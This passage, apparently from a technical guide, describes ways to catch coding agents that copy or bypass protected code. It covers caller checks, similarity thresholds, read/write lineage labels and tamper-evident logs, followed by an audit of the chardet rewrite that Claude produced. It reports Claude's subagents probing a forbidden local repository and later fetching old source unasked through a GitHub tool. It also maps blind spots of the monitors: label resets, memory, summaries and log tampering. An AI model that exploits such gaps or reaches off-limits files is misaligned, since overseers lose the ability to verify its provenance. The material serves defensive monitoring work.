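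The result for Change C is the same, because the handler now calls transfer_allowed. The check doesn't depend on how the new function looks. It also doesn't matter that check_limit calls only one other function, which puts it outside RepoReuse's 80% rule.

Including indirect callers in step 2 avoids some false alarms. If an agent moves the check_limit call into a helper function that the handler uses, the handler still reaches check_limit and stays on the list. Including indirect callers also catches a handler that stops calling the helper, even though the helper still calls check_limit.

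Some alarms will be harmless, for example when a function no longer handles money. The program should show deleted or renamed callers separately, since a renamed function may have lost its call in the same change.

#### A tested relative

The caller check described here is a proposed design, and its error rates are unknown. Researchers have tested a similar but more elaborate method on web applications, which use privilege checks to decide, for example, whether a user may delete a page. *Just-in-Time Detection of Protection-Impacting Changes on WordPress and MediaWiki* (Barrak, 2018) calls a statement "loss-affected" if every path to it passed a certain privilege check in the old version and at least one path no longer does in the new one.

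*Detection of protection-impacting changes during software evolution* (Laverdière and Merlo, 2018) used this kind of analysis to find changed lines that add or remove protection. Across 210 pairs of WordPress releases, such lines appeared in 41% of the pairs and made up 10.89% of all changed lines. A reviewer who cares only about privileges could therefore skip about 89% of the changed code. The study doesn't establish how many of the changes in protection were mistakes.

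According to Barrak, analyses of this kind took about 10 minutes per pair of releases for WordPress and 17 for MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. That is slow for a merge gate but possible. Barrak also tried a faster method, which predicted whether a commit affects protection from facts such as its size and its author's experience. The best precision for WordPress was 73.8%, compared with 62% for simply flagging every commit, since 62% of the WordPress commits affected protection.

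Barrak's 62% covers every privilege in the application, and a gate that broad would stop most changes. A caller check for a handful of protected functions should raise far fewer alarms.

#### Blind spots

The check compares two lists, so it can't flag code that was never on the first one. If an agent adds a bulk transfer feature with its own limit, no existing function loses its call to check_limit. The team can cover this case by requiring every function that sends money to reach check_limit. A program can list the functions that break this rule, but someone has to tell it which functions send money.

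Some calls aren't visible in the source code because the program chooses the function while it runs. For example, a settings file may name the function that checks transfers, or the program may look up the function in a table. Such a caller may be missing from both lists, and an edit to the settings file can replace check_limit without changing any code. A test that sends a transfer of 10,001 through the real handler and checks that it's rejected works in these cases too, as long as the agent can't edit the test unnoticed.

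A call can also remain in the code but lose its effect, for instance if the handler now makes it for only some customers. The path analysis that Barrak describes is better at catching this, because it requires the check on every path.

### Setting a threshold from the repository's history

Unlike the caller check, a similarity score needs a threshold. Prechelt and colleagues compared fixed thresholds with rules that adapt to the scores in a set of programs. One of the best rules starts from the third quartile, the score that three-quarters of the pairs don't exceed, and adds half the remaining distance to 100%. If the third quartile is 20%, the threshold is 20 + 0.5 × 80, or 60%. On the original student programs, where copies were rare, a fixed threshold of 50% did about as well as any adaptive rule.

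In a repository, most changed files have almost nothing in common with a given protected module. The third quartile will be close to zero, and the adaptive rule will also give a threshold of about 50%. The false alarms come from the few harmless files that do resemble the module, such as tests that repeat its logic or modules built from the same template. A team can find these in its own history:

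1. Take a few hundred recently merged changes, and compare each changed file with the protected modules as they were at the time. Use the same tool, measure and minimum length as the gate will use.
2. Keep the highest score from each change, and read the top twenty or so by hand. Some may be real copies that nobody noticed, and counting those as harmless would push the threshold too high.
3. Make several copies of each protected module with realistic edits: a changed constant, new names, added lines, or a request to an agent to tidy the code. Score these too.
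4. Choose a threshold above most of the harmless scores and below the scores of the edited copies.

Suppose a team scores 400 past changes, and the highest scores among harmless changes are 71%, 64%, 58% and 52%. A threshold of 60% would have flagged two of the 400 changes, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If agents propose 40 changes a day, that means about one false alarm every five days. A threshold of 75% would have flagged none, but with only 400 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at 95% confidence.

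Sometimes no threshold cleanly separates copies from other code. For the permutation programs, *JPlag* reports that a threshold of 39% found all six copied pairs but also flagged 28 of the 1,764 others (1.6%). A threshold of 68% raised no false alarms but missed five of the six copied pairs. If a protected module has the same problem, the team will have to rely on the caller check. Longer modules may allow a lower threshold than short ones, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each module.

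The history used to set the threshold should include changes by agents, because a threshold based only on people's work may be too low. In the crewAI project, for example, new functions written by agents resembled existing code more closely than those written by people.

When a reviewer accepts a duplicate, the team can record the hashes of both files so that the check stops reporting that pair. If either file changes later, its hash no longer matches and the check reports the pair again. This happens, for example, when the payments team fixes a bug in the original and the copy still has it.

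## Tracking what an agent read before it wrote

Lineage tracking records which files an agent read before each write, so it can show whether the agent opened the original code, which a similarity score can't do. Its weakness is that agents read many files they never copy from.

### A plain log of reads and writes

The simplest form of lineage tracking is a list of file accesses in order. For Change B, it might look like this:

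```text
10:02:11  read   transfers/api.py      lines 1-80   hash 7be1...
10:02:19  read   payments/limits.py    lines 1-60   hash 41c9...
10:03:05  write  transfers/limits.py   lines 1-60   hash d20f...
10:03:12  write  transfers/api.py      line 4       hash 93aa...
```

The agent read only two files before it wrote transfers/limits.py, so the reviewer can compare the new file with those two first. The hashes identify the versions the agent read, which helps if the payments team changes its module before the review. The log includes line numbers because agents often open only part of a long file. If the new code resembles lines the agent never opened, the resemblance needs another explanation. A log like this can also show that an agent opened files it was told to leave alone, as happened in the rewrite of chardet.

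The agent must not be able to edit the log. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant application that monitors its agent's actions and logs a fingerprint of every file they touch. None of the agent's tools can write to that log. A coding agent with a shell can usually change any file its user account can, so a team should keep the log under another account or on another machine.

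Plain logs are harder to use when text passes through several files. Suppose the agent copies payments/limits.py to tmp/old.py, then copies tmp/old.py to transfers/limits.py. A rule that looks for a copy from payments/ to transfers/ matches neither command. In *Tether*, which describes a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) calculate that a rule language without recursion needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns to cover chains of up to k steps with m kinds of copying action. For three kinds of action and four steps, that makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five steps still matches none of them. One broad rule could flag everything the agent writes after reading payments/limits.py, but it would also flag unrelated files.

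This limit doesn't apply to the merge gate, because a program that examines the whole log after the session can follow a chain of any length. Labels follow the chain while the agent is still working, so the harness can also warn the agent or block a write.

### Labels

A label is a mark that follows information from one place to another. In Tether's own policies, labels are levels of secrecy from Public to Secret, and when two are combined, the stricter one applies. The rules work with any labels that have a suitable way of combining. For lineage, a label can be the name of a protected module, and a file or context may have several labels.

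Tether keeps a set of labels for each file and another for the agent's context, which is the text that the language model is working with. Each action updates them as follows:

| Action | Effect on the context's labels | Effect on the file's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Adds the file's labels | None |
| Write to an existing file | None | Adds the context's labels |
| Create a file | None | Sets them to the context's labels |
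| Copy one file to another | None | Sets the target's labels to the source's |
| Combine several files into one | None | Sets the target's labels to those of all the sources |
| Delete a file | None | Removes them |

A direct copy does not change the context, because a command such as cp copies text between files without showing it to the model. Under the full rules, a copy also takes on any label on the destination folder, but no folder in the payments example has one.

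The rules deliberately overestimate a file's influence. Once the model has seen a file, it could use that file in anything it writes, so every later write receives the label. An outside observer of a program can't generally work out which input produced which output, and Sistla and colleagues prefer some false alarms to missed flows.

### Changes B and C under these rules

Give payments/limits.py the label "payments" and start with an empty context. For Change B, the agent opens the module, writes the copy and edits the import. It then corrects a spelling mistake in README.md:

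```text
Action                        Context     File written
read transfers/api.py         none        -
read payments/limits.py       payments    -
create transfers/limits.py    payments    payments
write transfers/api.py        payments    payments
write README.md               payments    payments
```

All three files get the label, but only transfers/limits.py contains copied code. The label on transfers/api.py is arguably useful, since that file now calls the copy, but the label on README.md is a false positive. Every file that the agent wrote during the rest of the session would also get the label.

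The result is more precise if the agent copies the module with cp and then raises the limit with a command that replaces 10_000 with 50_000, without displaying the file:

```text
Action                                            Context   File written
read transfers/api.py                             none      -
copy payments/limits.py to transfers/limits.py    none      payments
replace the number in transfers/limits.py         none      payments
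write transfers/api.py                            none      none
write README.md                                   none      none
```

Now only the copy has the label. If the agent had opened the copy to look for the number, the label would have entered the context, and both later writes would have received it.

Change C depends on whether the agent looked at check_limit before it wrote its own function:

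```text
Action                        Context     File written
read transfers/api.py         none        -
read payments/limits.py       payments    -
create transfers/policy.py    payments    payments
write transfers/api.py        payments    payments
```

If the agent skips the second line, neither file receives a label. A similarity score would probably be low in both cases, so the log gives the reviewer information that the text does not. The log still doesn't show whether transfer_allowed is based on the module, because the agent may have opened payments/limits.py only to see which error it raises.

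#### Edits that count as copies

Tether distinguishes a write from a copy by counting the files that the same process has read. It records a write if the process has read none, a copy if it has read one, and a combination if it has read several. A command that replaces a line in transfers/api.py has to read that file first, so under the published rules the command counts as a copy and doesn't pass on the context's labels, even though the new line came from the context.

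To track lineage, a team would do better to add the context's labels to every write. As a similar precaution, several rules in the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested check the context's labels as well as the source's before allowing a copy.

#### Keeping labels from spreading

With that adjustment, a single read of a protected file labels everything the agent writes afterwards. Such reads are common in legitimate work. In the RepoReuse benchmark, agents used their first turn to open most of the library functions they were expected to call, so an agent that correctly calls check_limit will often have read it first.

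The easiest remedy is to start a new session for each task, so that a read for one task doesn't label the files written for the next. Narrow labels also help. If only limits.py is labeled, rather than all of payments/, the agent can read the rest of the directory freely.

Tether has no action that removes a label from the context, though Sistla and colleagues note that one would be easy to add. In ActPlane, which enforces rules inside the operating system, labels are also permanent by default, but a fresh subprocess starts without the inherited labels. Such a reset can hide lineage. If the main agent has read check_limit and tells a fresh helper what to write, the helper's files may have no label even though their content depends on the module.

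### Recording at the agent's tools or in the operating system

The harness can record each request the agent makes to read or edit a file or to run a command. This is easy to set up, but when a command runs, the harness has only the command's text and output. The operating system handles every request to open a file, including those from scripts and the programs they start.

| What the agent does | Record at the tools | Record in the operating system |
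|---|---|---|
| Opens payments/limits.py with its file reader | The path and the lines shown | The path |
| Runs cp on payments/limits.py | The text of the command | A read of one file and a write of another |
| Runs a script that loads every file in payments/ | The command that started the script | Every file the script opens |
| Searches the repository for parse_date | The matching lines | Every file the search opens |

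The tool-level record is more exact for a search, because the harness has the text that reached the model, but it is nearly useless for a script that reads and writes files without printing anything. A team can keep both records and use the one that fits each action.

Tether runs each command in a temporary layer on top of the file system and traces its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. It works out the command's reads, writes and copies from these calls, and keeps the command's changes only if the policy allows all of those operations. If a program prints something after reading a file, Tether treats the model as having read that file. The tracer noticeably slowed the experiments, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

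ActPlane uses a faster method, running small programs inside the Linux kernel. A privileged process loads these programs and the team's rules before the agent starts, so the agent can't weaken them. ActPlane puts labels on processes, files and network addresses. A process that reads a labelled file acquires the label and passes it to the files it writes and the processes it starts. A rule can then block an action, kill the process that performed it, or just notify the agent. For rules about what an agent read before it wrote, notifying is usually enough, because the agent may have good reason to read a protected file and then write another one.

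Zheng and colleagues stored each set of labels in 64 bits, so updating a set takes one very quick operation. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule was triggered during these measurements. The delay is very small compared with the seconds a model takes to produce each response.

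A comparison by Zheng and colleagues shows how much it matters where an agent's actions are recorded. They tested 38 rules from real instruction files on 190 recordings of agent work, 114 of which contained a violation. ActPlane reacted to 77.2% of the violations. Three checks at the level of the agent's tools reacted to between 34% and 40%, although one of them also used labels. All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule with a direct tool call, so the gap came mainly from actions inside scripts and other programs. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 permitted cases, 17 times because a language model had translated the written rule too broadly. Many of those cases were designed to resemble violations, so ordinary work should cause fewer errors.

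ActPlane can link a read of payments/limits.py to a later write of transfers/policy.py, but it can't determine whether the two files have anything in common because it doesn't inspect their contents.

### False alarms in Tether's test

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Tether wrongly blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs (2.3%) in MonitoringBenchHonest, which contains system administration tasks, and 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) in LinuxArena, which contains software engineering tasks. The policy covered secret files, protected system files and network connections, so these rates describe security policies in general. Nobody has measured how often the same method would wrongly flag copied code.

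The 74 false alarms had three causes:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected system file although the task hadn't asked for it, for example while installing a package.
- In 17 runs, the agent read a file marked secret or sensitive, for example through a search that opened every file on the machine.
- In 7 runs, the agent contacted a website that the task hadn't listed.

The searches matter most for lineage. A recursive search opens each file to look for a word, even if it prints nothing from most of them. The operating system reports the same kind of read whether or not the search prints anything from a file, so Tether labels the context as if the model had seen every file the search opened. Sistla and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of monitoring system calls.

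In the payments service, a search for parse_date across the repository would open payments/limits.py and label the rest of the session. Agents search repositories often, so this problem could be far more common for lineage than the 17 runs suggest. A team can reduce it by taking search results from the harness's record, which contains only the lines the model received.

The rates may also be optimistic for a new project. Sistla and colleagues refined their policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, and they set its labels and permissions separately for each task. The main test also left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can detect and block but can't yet follow in detail.

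Judging 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs required inspecting content, so those runs were unsuitable for any monitor of this kind. Change C raises the same difficulty, because only its content shows that it replaces the transfer limit.

### What a log of reads can't show

#### Code from training

When a model reproduces a library from its training data, the log contains a write with no matching read, as it would for original code. The lack of a matching read therefore doesn't prove that the implementation is independent.

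For Change A, the log helps only if the date code came from somewhere the tracker covers. A team can label the folder that holds installed packages, and Tether can also label data from a network address. utils/dates.py would then receive the label if the agent copied the 200 lines from an installed package or a website, but not if the model recalled them.

#### Earlier sessions

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes agents with no memory, agents that remember only the current session, and agents whose memory persists between sessions. An agent with persistent memory could read check_limit on Monday, save a description of it, and use that description to write transfer_allowed on Tuesday. Tuesday's log would show that the agent consulted its memory, but not that it had read check_limit.

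Labels can carry over from one session to the next if the agent's memory is an ordinary file and the team stores the labels between sessions. The file gets the label when the agent writes to it on Monday, and the context gets the label when the agent reads the file on Tuesday. This is harder when the memory is in a database, because Tether doesn't track which entry a query returns.

#### Facts passed on in a summary

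One agent can read the original code and describe it to another that never opens it. *Launder-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rewritten repositories, creates its test cases in a similar way. It turns a repository into specifications and tests of its behaviour, hides the source, and has a coding agent rebuild the program from the specifications. A log that covers only the rebuilding agent would contain no read of the original code.

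If the tracker covers both stages, it copies the original's label to the specification and then to the new code. The label shows that information from the original reached the rewrite, but not whether that information was program text or only a description of what the program does. If a person types the description into the prompt, the tracker has no labelled file to follow.

The harness's summaries raise a similar problem. When the harness compacts a long conversation, the text of check_limit may disappear from the context while details such as the error it raises remain. The context should therefore keep its labels after compaction.

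### Checking whether someone altered the log

A log from a contractor or another company may have changed since the session ended. If the receiving team can get the original log with its signature or hash chain, it should use that to check for changes. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so changing one entry breaks the link to the next. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recompute every link, so the team also needs a signature or a separately stored copy of the last hash.

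Exported logs often lose this data. In *TrajMark*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a check that uses only the visible actions. While the agent works, a program around it inserts extra read-only actions, called seals. A secret key and the preceding part of the log determine which of twelve kinds of seal comes next. To check the log later, someone with the key recalculates the seals and looks for any that don't match.

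If someone alters a protected part of the log, the old seal still matches by chance about one time in twelve. More seals cover pairs of neighbouring segments, which lowers the chance of missing a simple change to about one in 144. A final seal covers whatever remains at the end.

In a test with three agent programs and three models, TrajMark detected 95.5% to 100% of single edits to the parts it protects, depending on the combination. It can't identify the exact action that changed. When it located a change, the region it reported had a median width of 15 actions, in logs that averaged about 41. In the agent program SWE-agent, the seals added about seven actions per run, or 22%. Agents solved 26.9% of tasks with TrajMark and 26.3% without it.

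TrajMark has a serious gap for tracking lineage because it doesn't protect the names of files that the agent read while exploring. It does protect the number of reads of each kind, as well as the order and targets of edits and test runs. TrajMark could therefore detect that someone had removed the line "read payments/limits.py" from the log, since the count would change, but it might miss a change to the file name in that line. A team that relies on the file names should ask for a signed log, though a signature establishes only that the entries haven't changed, not that the logger recorded every read.

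### Combining access and resemblance

Access and resemblance are stronger evidence together. Under the combined test, a write is suspect when the agent had read the original and the result resembles it. The test takes four steps:

1. For each new or changed file, list the protected files that the agent had read before the write, including any reached through intermediate copies.
2. Compare the added code with the versions of those files that the agent read.
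3. Flag the write if the similarity exceeds the module's threshold.
4. Show the reviewer the read, the write and the matching lines together.

Change B meets both conditions. The README.md edit has the label but does not resemble payments/limits.py, so it passes. A file that happens to resemble that module also passes this test if the agent had no access to the module.

| | The new code resembles the original | The new code doesn't resemble it |
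|---|---|---|
| The agent had read the original | Probable copy, as in Change B | An ordinary look-up, or a rewrite as in Change C |
| The log contains no such read | Recall from training, a route outside the log, or an independent implementation | No sign of copying |

*Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) measured a simple version of this link for another purpose, using 24,957 edits to code and data files from one developer's sessions with Claude Code. It links an edit to earlier output if both contain the same distinctive token, such as a number of at least three digits or a long name like channel_id. The token must have appeared in that output first, and tokens that the agent used in ten or more projects don't count.

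By this measure, 11.6% of the edits contained a token that the agent had first seen in the output of a program it ran. Another 31.4% contained no such token, but did contain tokens first seen when a shell command displayed existing files. The study found neither link for the remaining 57.0%. That group includes edits that drew on training and edits that drew on files the agent opened through its editor, so it doesn't measure how much code came from training.

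The 31.4% covers reads of any file, and reusing existing names is normal in programming. The figure suggests that one shared name is too weak a sign of resemblance, because a gate that used it for every file might flag about a third of all edits. For a protected module, a team can count only names that occur nowhere else in the repository. If MAX_TRANSFER is such a name, it would link the copy in Change B to payments/limits.py. This comparison would miss a copy with new names, but a tool that compares structure, such as JPlag, could still find it.

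A recorded read can also justify a lower similarity threshold. Suppose the team normally flags new files that are at least 60% similar to payments/limits.py. If the agent opened that module shortly before the write, a score of 45% may be worth reviewing. The team needs to set both thresholds from its own history. It can't multiply the false-positive rates of the two checks to estimate the combined rate, because an agent that uses a protected module as a model for legitimate code will often meet both conditions.

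The combined test shouldn't replace the checks that work without a log. Change C passes the combined test because the new function doesn't resemble the old one, but the caller check still reports that the transfer handler no longer reaches check_limit. For third-party code, resemblance alone should be enough to stop an undeclared copy, because a vulnerable function is just as vulnerable if the model recalled it from training. If the log has gaps, for example because a background process ran outside the tracker, the reviewer should treat access as unknown and judge the resemblance on its own.

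## How the chardet 7 rewrite was audited

Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, the scheme that maps its bytes to letters. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, replaced all of its code with a version written by Anthropic's model Claude and gave it a new licence. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the old licence still applied. Blanchard answered in *chardet rewrite controversy* with a log of the old files that Claude had read and measurements of how much the old and new code have in common.

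Blanchard is an interested party. He chose the measures and decided which events belonged in the log. However, he published the session transcripts, which he says are unredacted, and both versions of the library are public. Anyone can repeat the measurements, but it's harder for an outsider to confirm that no transcript is missing.

### The licence dispute

Pilgrim created chardet in 2006 by porting Mozilla C++ code to Python. He released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012. The library now has more than 130 million downloads a month. Python's developers considered it for the standard library in 2015 but could not include it because of the LGPL.

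Blanchard also wanted a faster design. Version 6 correctly identified 88% of the files in his test set, up from 65% for version 5.2, but it processed 11 files per second, down from 55. Each new language had added detectors that ran on every byte.

He wrote a list of requirements and told Claude to start from an empty repository, leave the existing chardet code alone and use no LGPL code. The rewrite took five days. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) announced version 7.0.0 on 2 March under the permissive MIT licence. It described the release as having the same package name and public interface and running 41 times as fast as version 6. A team with chardet on its allow-list could have received the rewrite as an ordinary update.

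Two days later, Pilgrim published an objection, quoted in *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026). He wrote that the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the old code, that the rewrite was therefore not a clean-room implementation, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

In a clean-room implementation, one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team writes new code from the specification without seeing the original. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, gives the best-known example, Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM PC's built-in software. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, describes this separation of teams as best practice for managing copyright issues.

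Blanchard calls his process an approximation of this. He wrote the specification and Claude wrote the code, but both had prior exposure to the old library. He argues that having Claude write the code at least kept habits from his decade of work on the old library out of the new one.

### The access log

The log begins on 25 February. A subagent, a helper session that the main agent starts for part of a task, tried to list every file in Blanchard's local copy of the old repository. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted the session, then refused again when the subagent tried to list the folder that contained the repository. After he moved the new project to a folder that didn't share a parent with the old repository, Claude stopped looking for it that way. Claude took nothing from the old code in these attempts.

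On the same day, Blanchard told Claude to fetch charsets.py, a file he had written for version 6. The file sorts encodings into eras, such as modern web encodings and older regional ones. Claude used this classification so that the new version would match the old one.

He also told Claude to look at two files for help with preparing training data, which the new library needs for its statistical models. From create_language_model.py and languages.py, Claude took three kinds of data:

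- which languages use which encodings
- which characters to substitute when an encoding lacks the right one
- how to split Vietnamese letters into parts for one Windows encoding

Blanchard told Claude not to copy code from languages.py, and the new code has a different structure. But the substitution pairs are identical in both versions.

On 26 February, he asked for a speed comparison with versions 5.2 and 6. Claude read each version's \_\_init\_\_.py file to find out how to call it, and took the names, types and default values of the parameters.

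Claude's largest exposure to the old source came on 27 February, while it was adding support for some of version 6's options. Nobody had told it to open that source. One subagent read the published documentation, and others fetched universaldetector.py and \_\_init\_\_.py from version 6 and read them in full. The earlier precautions had applied to the local copy, but these files were fetched through a tool that connects the agent to GitHub.

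The file universaldetector.py is about 567 lines long. Claude took from it a confidence threshold of 0.20, a map of encoding names called LEGACY_MAP, the behaviour of one option, and the names of public attributes and functions. The file also contains design patterns that go back to Mozilla, including the logic that starts the detectors and compares their confidence. Blanchard acknowledges that this was the kind of exposure he had wanted to avoid.

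He answers first that the detection engine, which identifies encodings, was finished and committed two days before the read. That is good evidence for the engine as it stood on 25 February, but not for later edits. He also points out that git blame attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. This is weaker evidence, because git blame shows who last changed a line, and that person may have restyled it without devising what it does.

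#### Gaps between the log and the summaries

In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard wrote that he had started with "no access to the old source tree". The log shows that Claude fetched old files on the first day because Blanchard asked it to. Willison noticed one of these reads, of charsets.py, in the rewrite plan Blanchard had published with the code.

Blanchard wrote in his later summary that subagents read old source code in three sessions. His log lists five sessions in which Claude read old files, so he may have counted more narrowly in the summary. He mentions one further access only as an exception in his list of files that Claude never opened. The list includes the old language models, "beyond grepping for charset_name strings", which means Claude searched those files for one name. A reviewer should therefore work from the transcripts rather than a summary, even when the summary's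 author is trying to be open.

According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the files containing the individual detectors, the state machines that check byte sequences, or the tables of character frequencies. These files handle most of the old library's detection.

#### Knowledge from outside the sessions

The log can't show what Claude had learned about chardet in training, so Blanchard asked Claude to describe chardet's architecture without searching the web or running commands. Claude described the hierarchy of detectors, the two-table design of the state machines and the use of character frequencies to decide close cases. But it left out three detectors, got a confidence formula wrong and invented names for states that have only numbers in the source.

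Blanchard concludes that Claude had learned the design well but had not reliably memorized the code. He adds that a model is far more likely to reproduce text in its context than text from its training, which is a good reason to keep an access log. But he had asked Claude to describe the architecture, so the mistakes don't show how much source code it could have reproduced if asked.

The log also doesn't cover Blanchard's own memory. He chose the requirements and directed the design, so his knowledge of the old library could have reached Claude through his instructions.

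### The three similarity measures

Moumoula (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, takes no side in the dispute but notes that similarity scores have become the evidence people offer for such rewrites. Blanchard used git blame and two similarity tools. The tools gave these results:

| Versions compared | JPlag, average | JPlag, maximum | Copydetect, average | Copydetect, maximum |
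|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 and 6.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0 and 7.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |
| 1.0 and 7.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of 3.30% appears twice by coincidence.

#### Git blame

Version 1.0 had 7,188 lines, all from Pilgrim. Version 6 still had 1,207 lines under his name, and version 7 has none. Blanchard also ran git blame with the -C option given three times, which makes it search most widely for copied lines. It attributed all 3,931 lines of version 7 to Blanchard.

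Claude wrote most or all of those lines, so the result shows only who committed the code. It also doesn't rule out copying from Blanchard's own earlier work, because git blame would still have credited him if Claude had copied one of the 510 lines in universaldetector.py already credited to him.

The test shows that no line of Pilgrim's code survives in a form Git recognises. But Git searches only the history it has, and the rewrite began in an empty repository, so anyone repeating the test should first check that the repository's history includes the old files.

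#### JPlag

Between versions 6 and 7, JPlag found three matches with a total of 47 tokens:

- 18 tokens of import statements, which import different things in the two versions
- 15 tokens that set up a command-line program
- 14 tokens in which a list of language codes happens to resemble a series of variables set to false

Any two Python programs might produce matches like these. There are so few that Blanchard could print all of them beside the old code. That listing is more useful to a reviewer than the percentage, because 47 matching tokens from a distinctive algorithm would have given the same score.

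The maximum of 1.30% is a share of version 7, the shorter program, which therefore has about 3,600 tokens. The average is much lower because version 6 is far longer. Version 6 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated language models, while version 7 has 4,000.

#### The jump from version 5.2 to version 6

Versions 5.2 and 6 show that average similarity can be low even when code was copied. Blanchard kept the old detection code in version 6 but added a great deal of new material around it, so JPlag's average similarity was only 3.30%. Nobody disputes that version 6 derives from version 5.2, and it kept the LGPL.

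A scaled-down example gives the same figures. Suppose the old version has 1,000 tokens, of which 800 occur in a new version with 47,500 tokens. JPlag's original formula gives an average of 2 × 800 / (1,000 + 47,500), or 3.3%. The maximum is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. Someone who saw only the average might think the old code was gone, although 80% of its tokens were still there.

The scores also show which definition of the average Blanchard's version of JPlag used. It wasn't a plain average of the two shares, which can't be less than half the maximum and so would have been at least 40% here.

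The maximum similarity between versions 6 and 7 is also very low, so the difference in length isn't hiding a large copy. But relying on a single threshold can be misleading. Version 3.0 continued version 2.3, yet their maximum similarity was only 44.49%, so a check with a 50% threshold would have missed the connection.

#### Copydetect

Copydetect uses winnowing and reports results by file. The highest score between versions 6 and 7, 59.21%, is for \_\_main\_\_.py, a three-line file that starts the program from the command line. Almost every Python package that can run this way has a similar file. A gate that acted only on the highest score would have blocked the change because of this file.

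The next file, languages.py, scored 25%. Blanchard attributes this to a common way of declaring data classes and to the names of encodings. Two other files, including universaldetector.py, scored about 10% each.

That 10% deserves more attention than the 59%. Part of it comes from public names that Blanchard kept so that existing programs would still work. He calls two other overlaps substantive: a method of recognising some encodings by counting null bytes, and a map of equivalent encodings. Both match the file that, according to the log, the subagents read in full on 27 February.

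Blanchard argues that another programmer would arrive at both the map and the null counting independently. But the log lists the entries of LEGACY_MAP among the things Claude took from that file, which suggests that the map came from there. If the commit history shows that the null-counting code was already in place on 25 February, the code can't have come from the later read, though Claude may still have known the method from training.

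### Access, similarity and the Altai filter

Copying in the everyday sense doesn't always infringe copyright. In the United States, someone without direct proof of copying usually tries to show that the other party had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. A clean room lets the second team deny access. Blanchard maintained chardet for more than a decade, so he can't deny access, and his case depends on the new code not being substantially similar to the old code in those parts.

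For software, he relies on a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 case. It has three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the original program at several levels, from its general purpose through its structure down to individual lines.
2. **Filtration.** At each level, remove what copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard programming idioms and anything the task dictates.
3. **Comparison.** Check whether the other program contains a substantial part of what remains.

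A similarity tool makes no such distinction. It counts a standard import statement just as it counts an original algorithm, and it may miss a distinctive structure that someone has expressed in new code. Blanchard therefore went through the overlaps one by one. Put together with the log, his argument looks like this:

| What the versions share | What Claude had read | Why Blanchard discounts it |
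|---|---|---|
| Imports, command-line setup and start file | No specific read in the log | They are standard idioms |
| Character substitutions | create_language_model.py | Encoding standards dictate them, and he wrote the file |
| Classification of encodings by era | charsets.py | He wrote the file and can license it as he likes |
| Map of equivalent encodings | universaldetector.py | It states facts about encodings |
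| Counting null bytes | universaldetector.py, after the engine was finished | There are few ways to do it in Python |
| Public names and parameters | \_\_init\_\_.py and universaldetector.py | Existing programs need them |

The task doesn't require the classification by era. Blanchard himself describes it as a set of decisions he made, so he relies on owning it. A company whose agent had copied a similar table from someone else's library couldn't use that argument.

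Next, he compares the structure of the two programs. The old library runs dozens of detectors side by side, each with its own running confidence score. Version 7 has twelve steps in a fixed order, and each step either returns an answer or narrows the list of candidates. The old library checks many encodings with its own tables of valid byte sequences, while version 7 calls Python's built-in decoder. For scoring, the old library sorts pairs of characters into four levels of likelihood, and version 7 compares the frequencies of byte pairs with a large table for each encoding.

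As a further check, Blanchard looked at encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM. They also rule out impossible encodings before ranking the rest by statistics, which supports his view that the task leads programmers to these techniques. The IBM detector is a weaker control because it drew on the same Mozilla research paper as chardet. He also compared only the detectors' designs, so this check provides no similarity score for independent programs to compare with the 1.30%.

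### Objections and replies

Pilgrim is right that the rewrite was not done in a clean room, and Blanchard concedes this. Blanchard replies that a clean room is only a means of ensuring that the new code is independent, and that he can show its independence by measuring the code itself. He appears to be right that the law does not require a clean room. But without one, he has no second defence if someone finds protected material in version 7.

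Corbet doubts that measuring similarity can replace separation from the original code. An agent can easily rewrite code in another style, and similarity tools will find almost nothing. If someone had Claude translate chardet into Lisp, the similarity score would be low, but most people would say the translation derives from the original. Chardet began as a translation of Mozilla's C++ code and, by Blanchard's account, inherited its licence from there. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) adds that similarity beyond the literal text can still support an infringement claim. Blanchard's best answer to both objections is the comparison of structures, because a faithful translation would have kept the parallel detectors.

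Lawyers who have commented mostly side with Blanchard on copyright. Willison quotes Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current LGPL and saw no basis for requiring version 7 to use that licence. Fontana noted that nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new code. Meeker thinks this analysis is probably right. The Build's *You never actually own a project* sides with Pilgrim, arguing that rewriting the library with Claude gave Blanchard no right to change its licence.

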